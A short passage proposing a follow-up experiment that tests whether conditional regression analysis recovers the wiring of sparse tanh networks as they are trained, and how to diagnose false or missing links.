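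A useful next test would start with a network that resembles the favourable cases and change it gradually. An experimenter could build a sparse tanh network with weak random weights and independent noise, similar to Simeon's, and confirm that conditional analysis recovers its wiring. They could then train it on a task while holding the absent connections at zero, and repeat the analysis on versions saved at regular intervals. If false links appeared as the units became more correlated, the likely cause would be redundancy combined with a linear model, and repeating the regression with the tanh of each trace would show how much of the error came from the linear model. If real links disappeared but no false ones appeared, the experimenter could check whether the missing connections came from saturated units by comparing their weights with the corresponding Jacobian entries.
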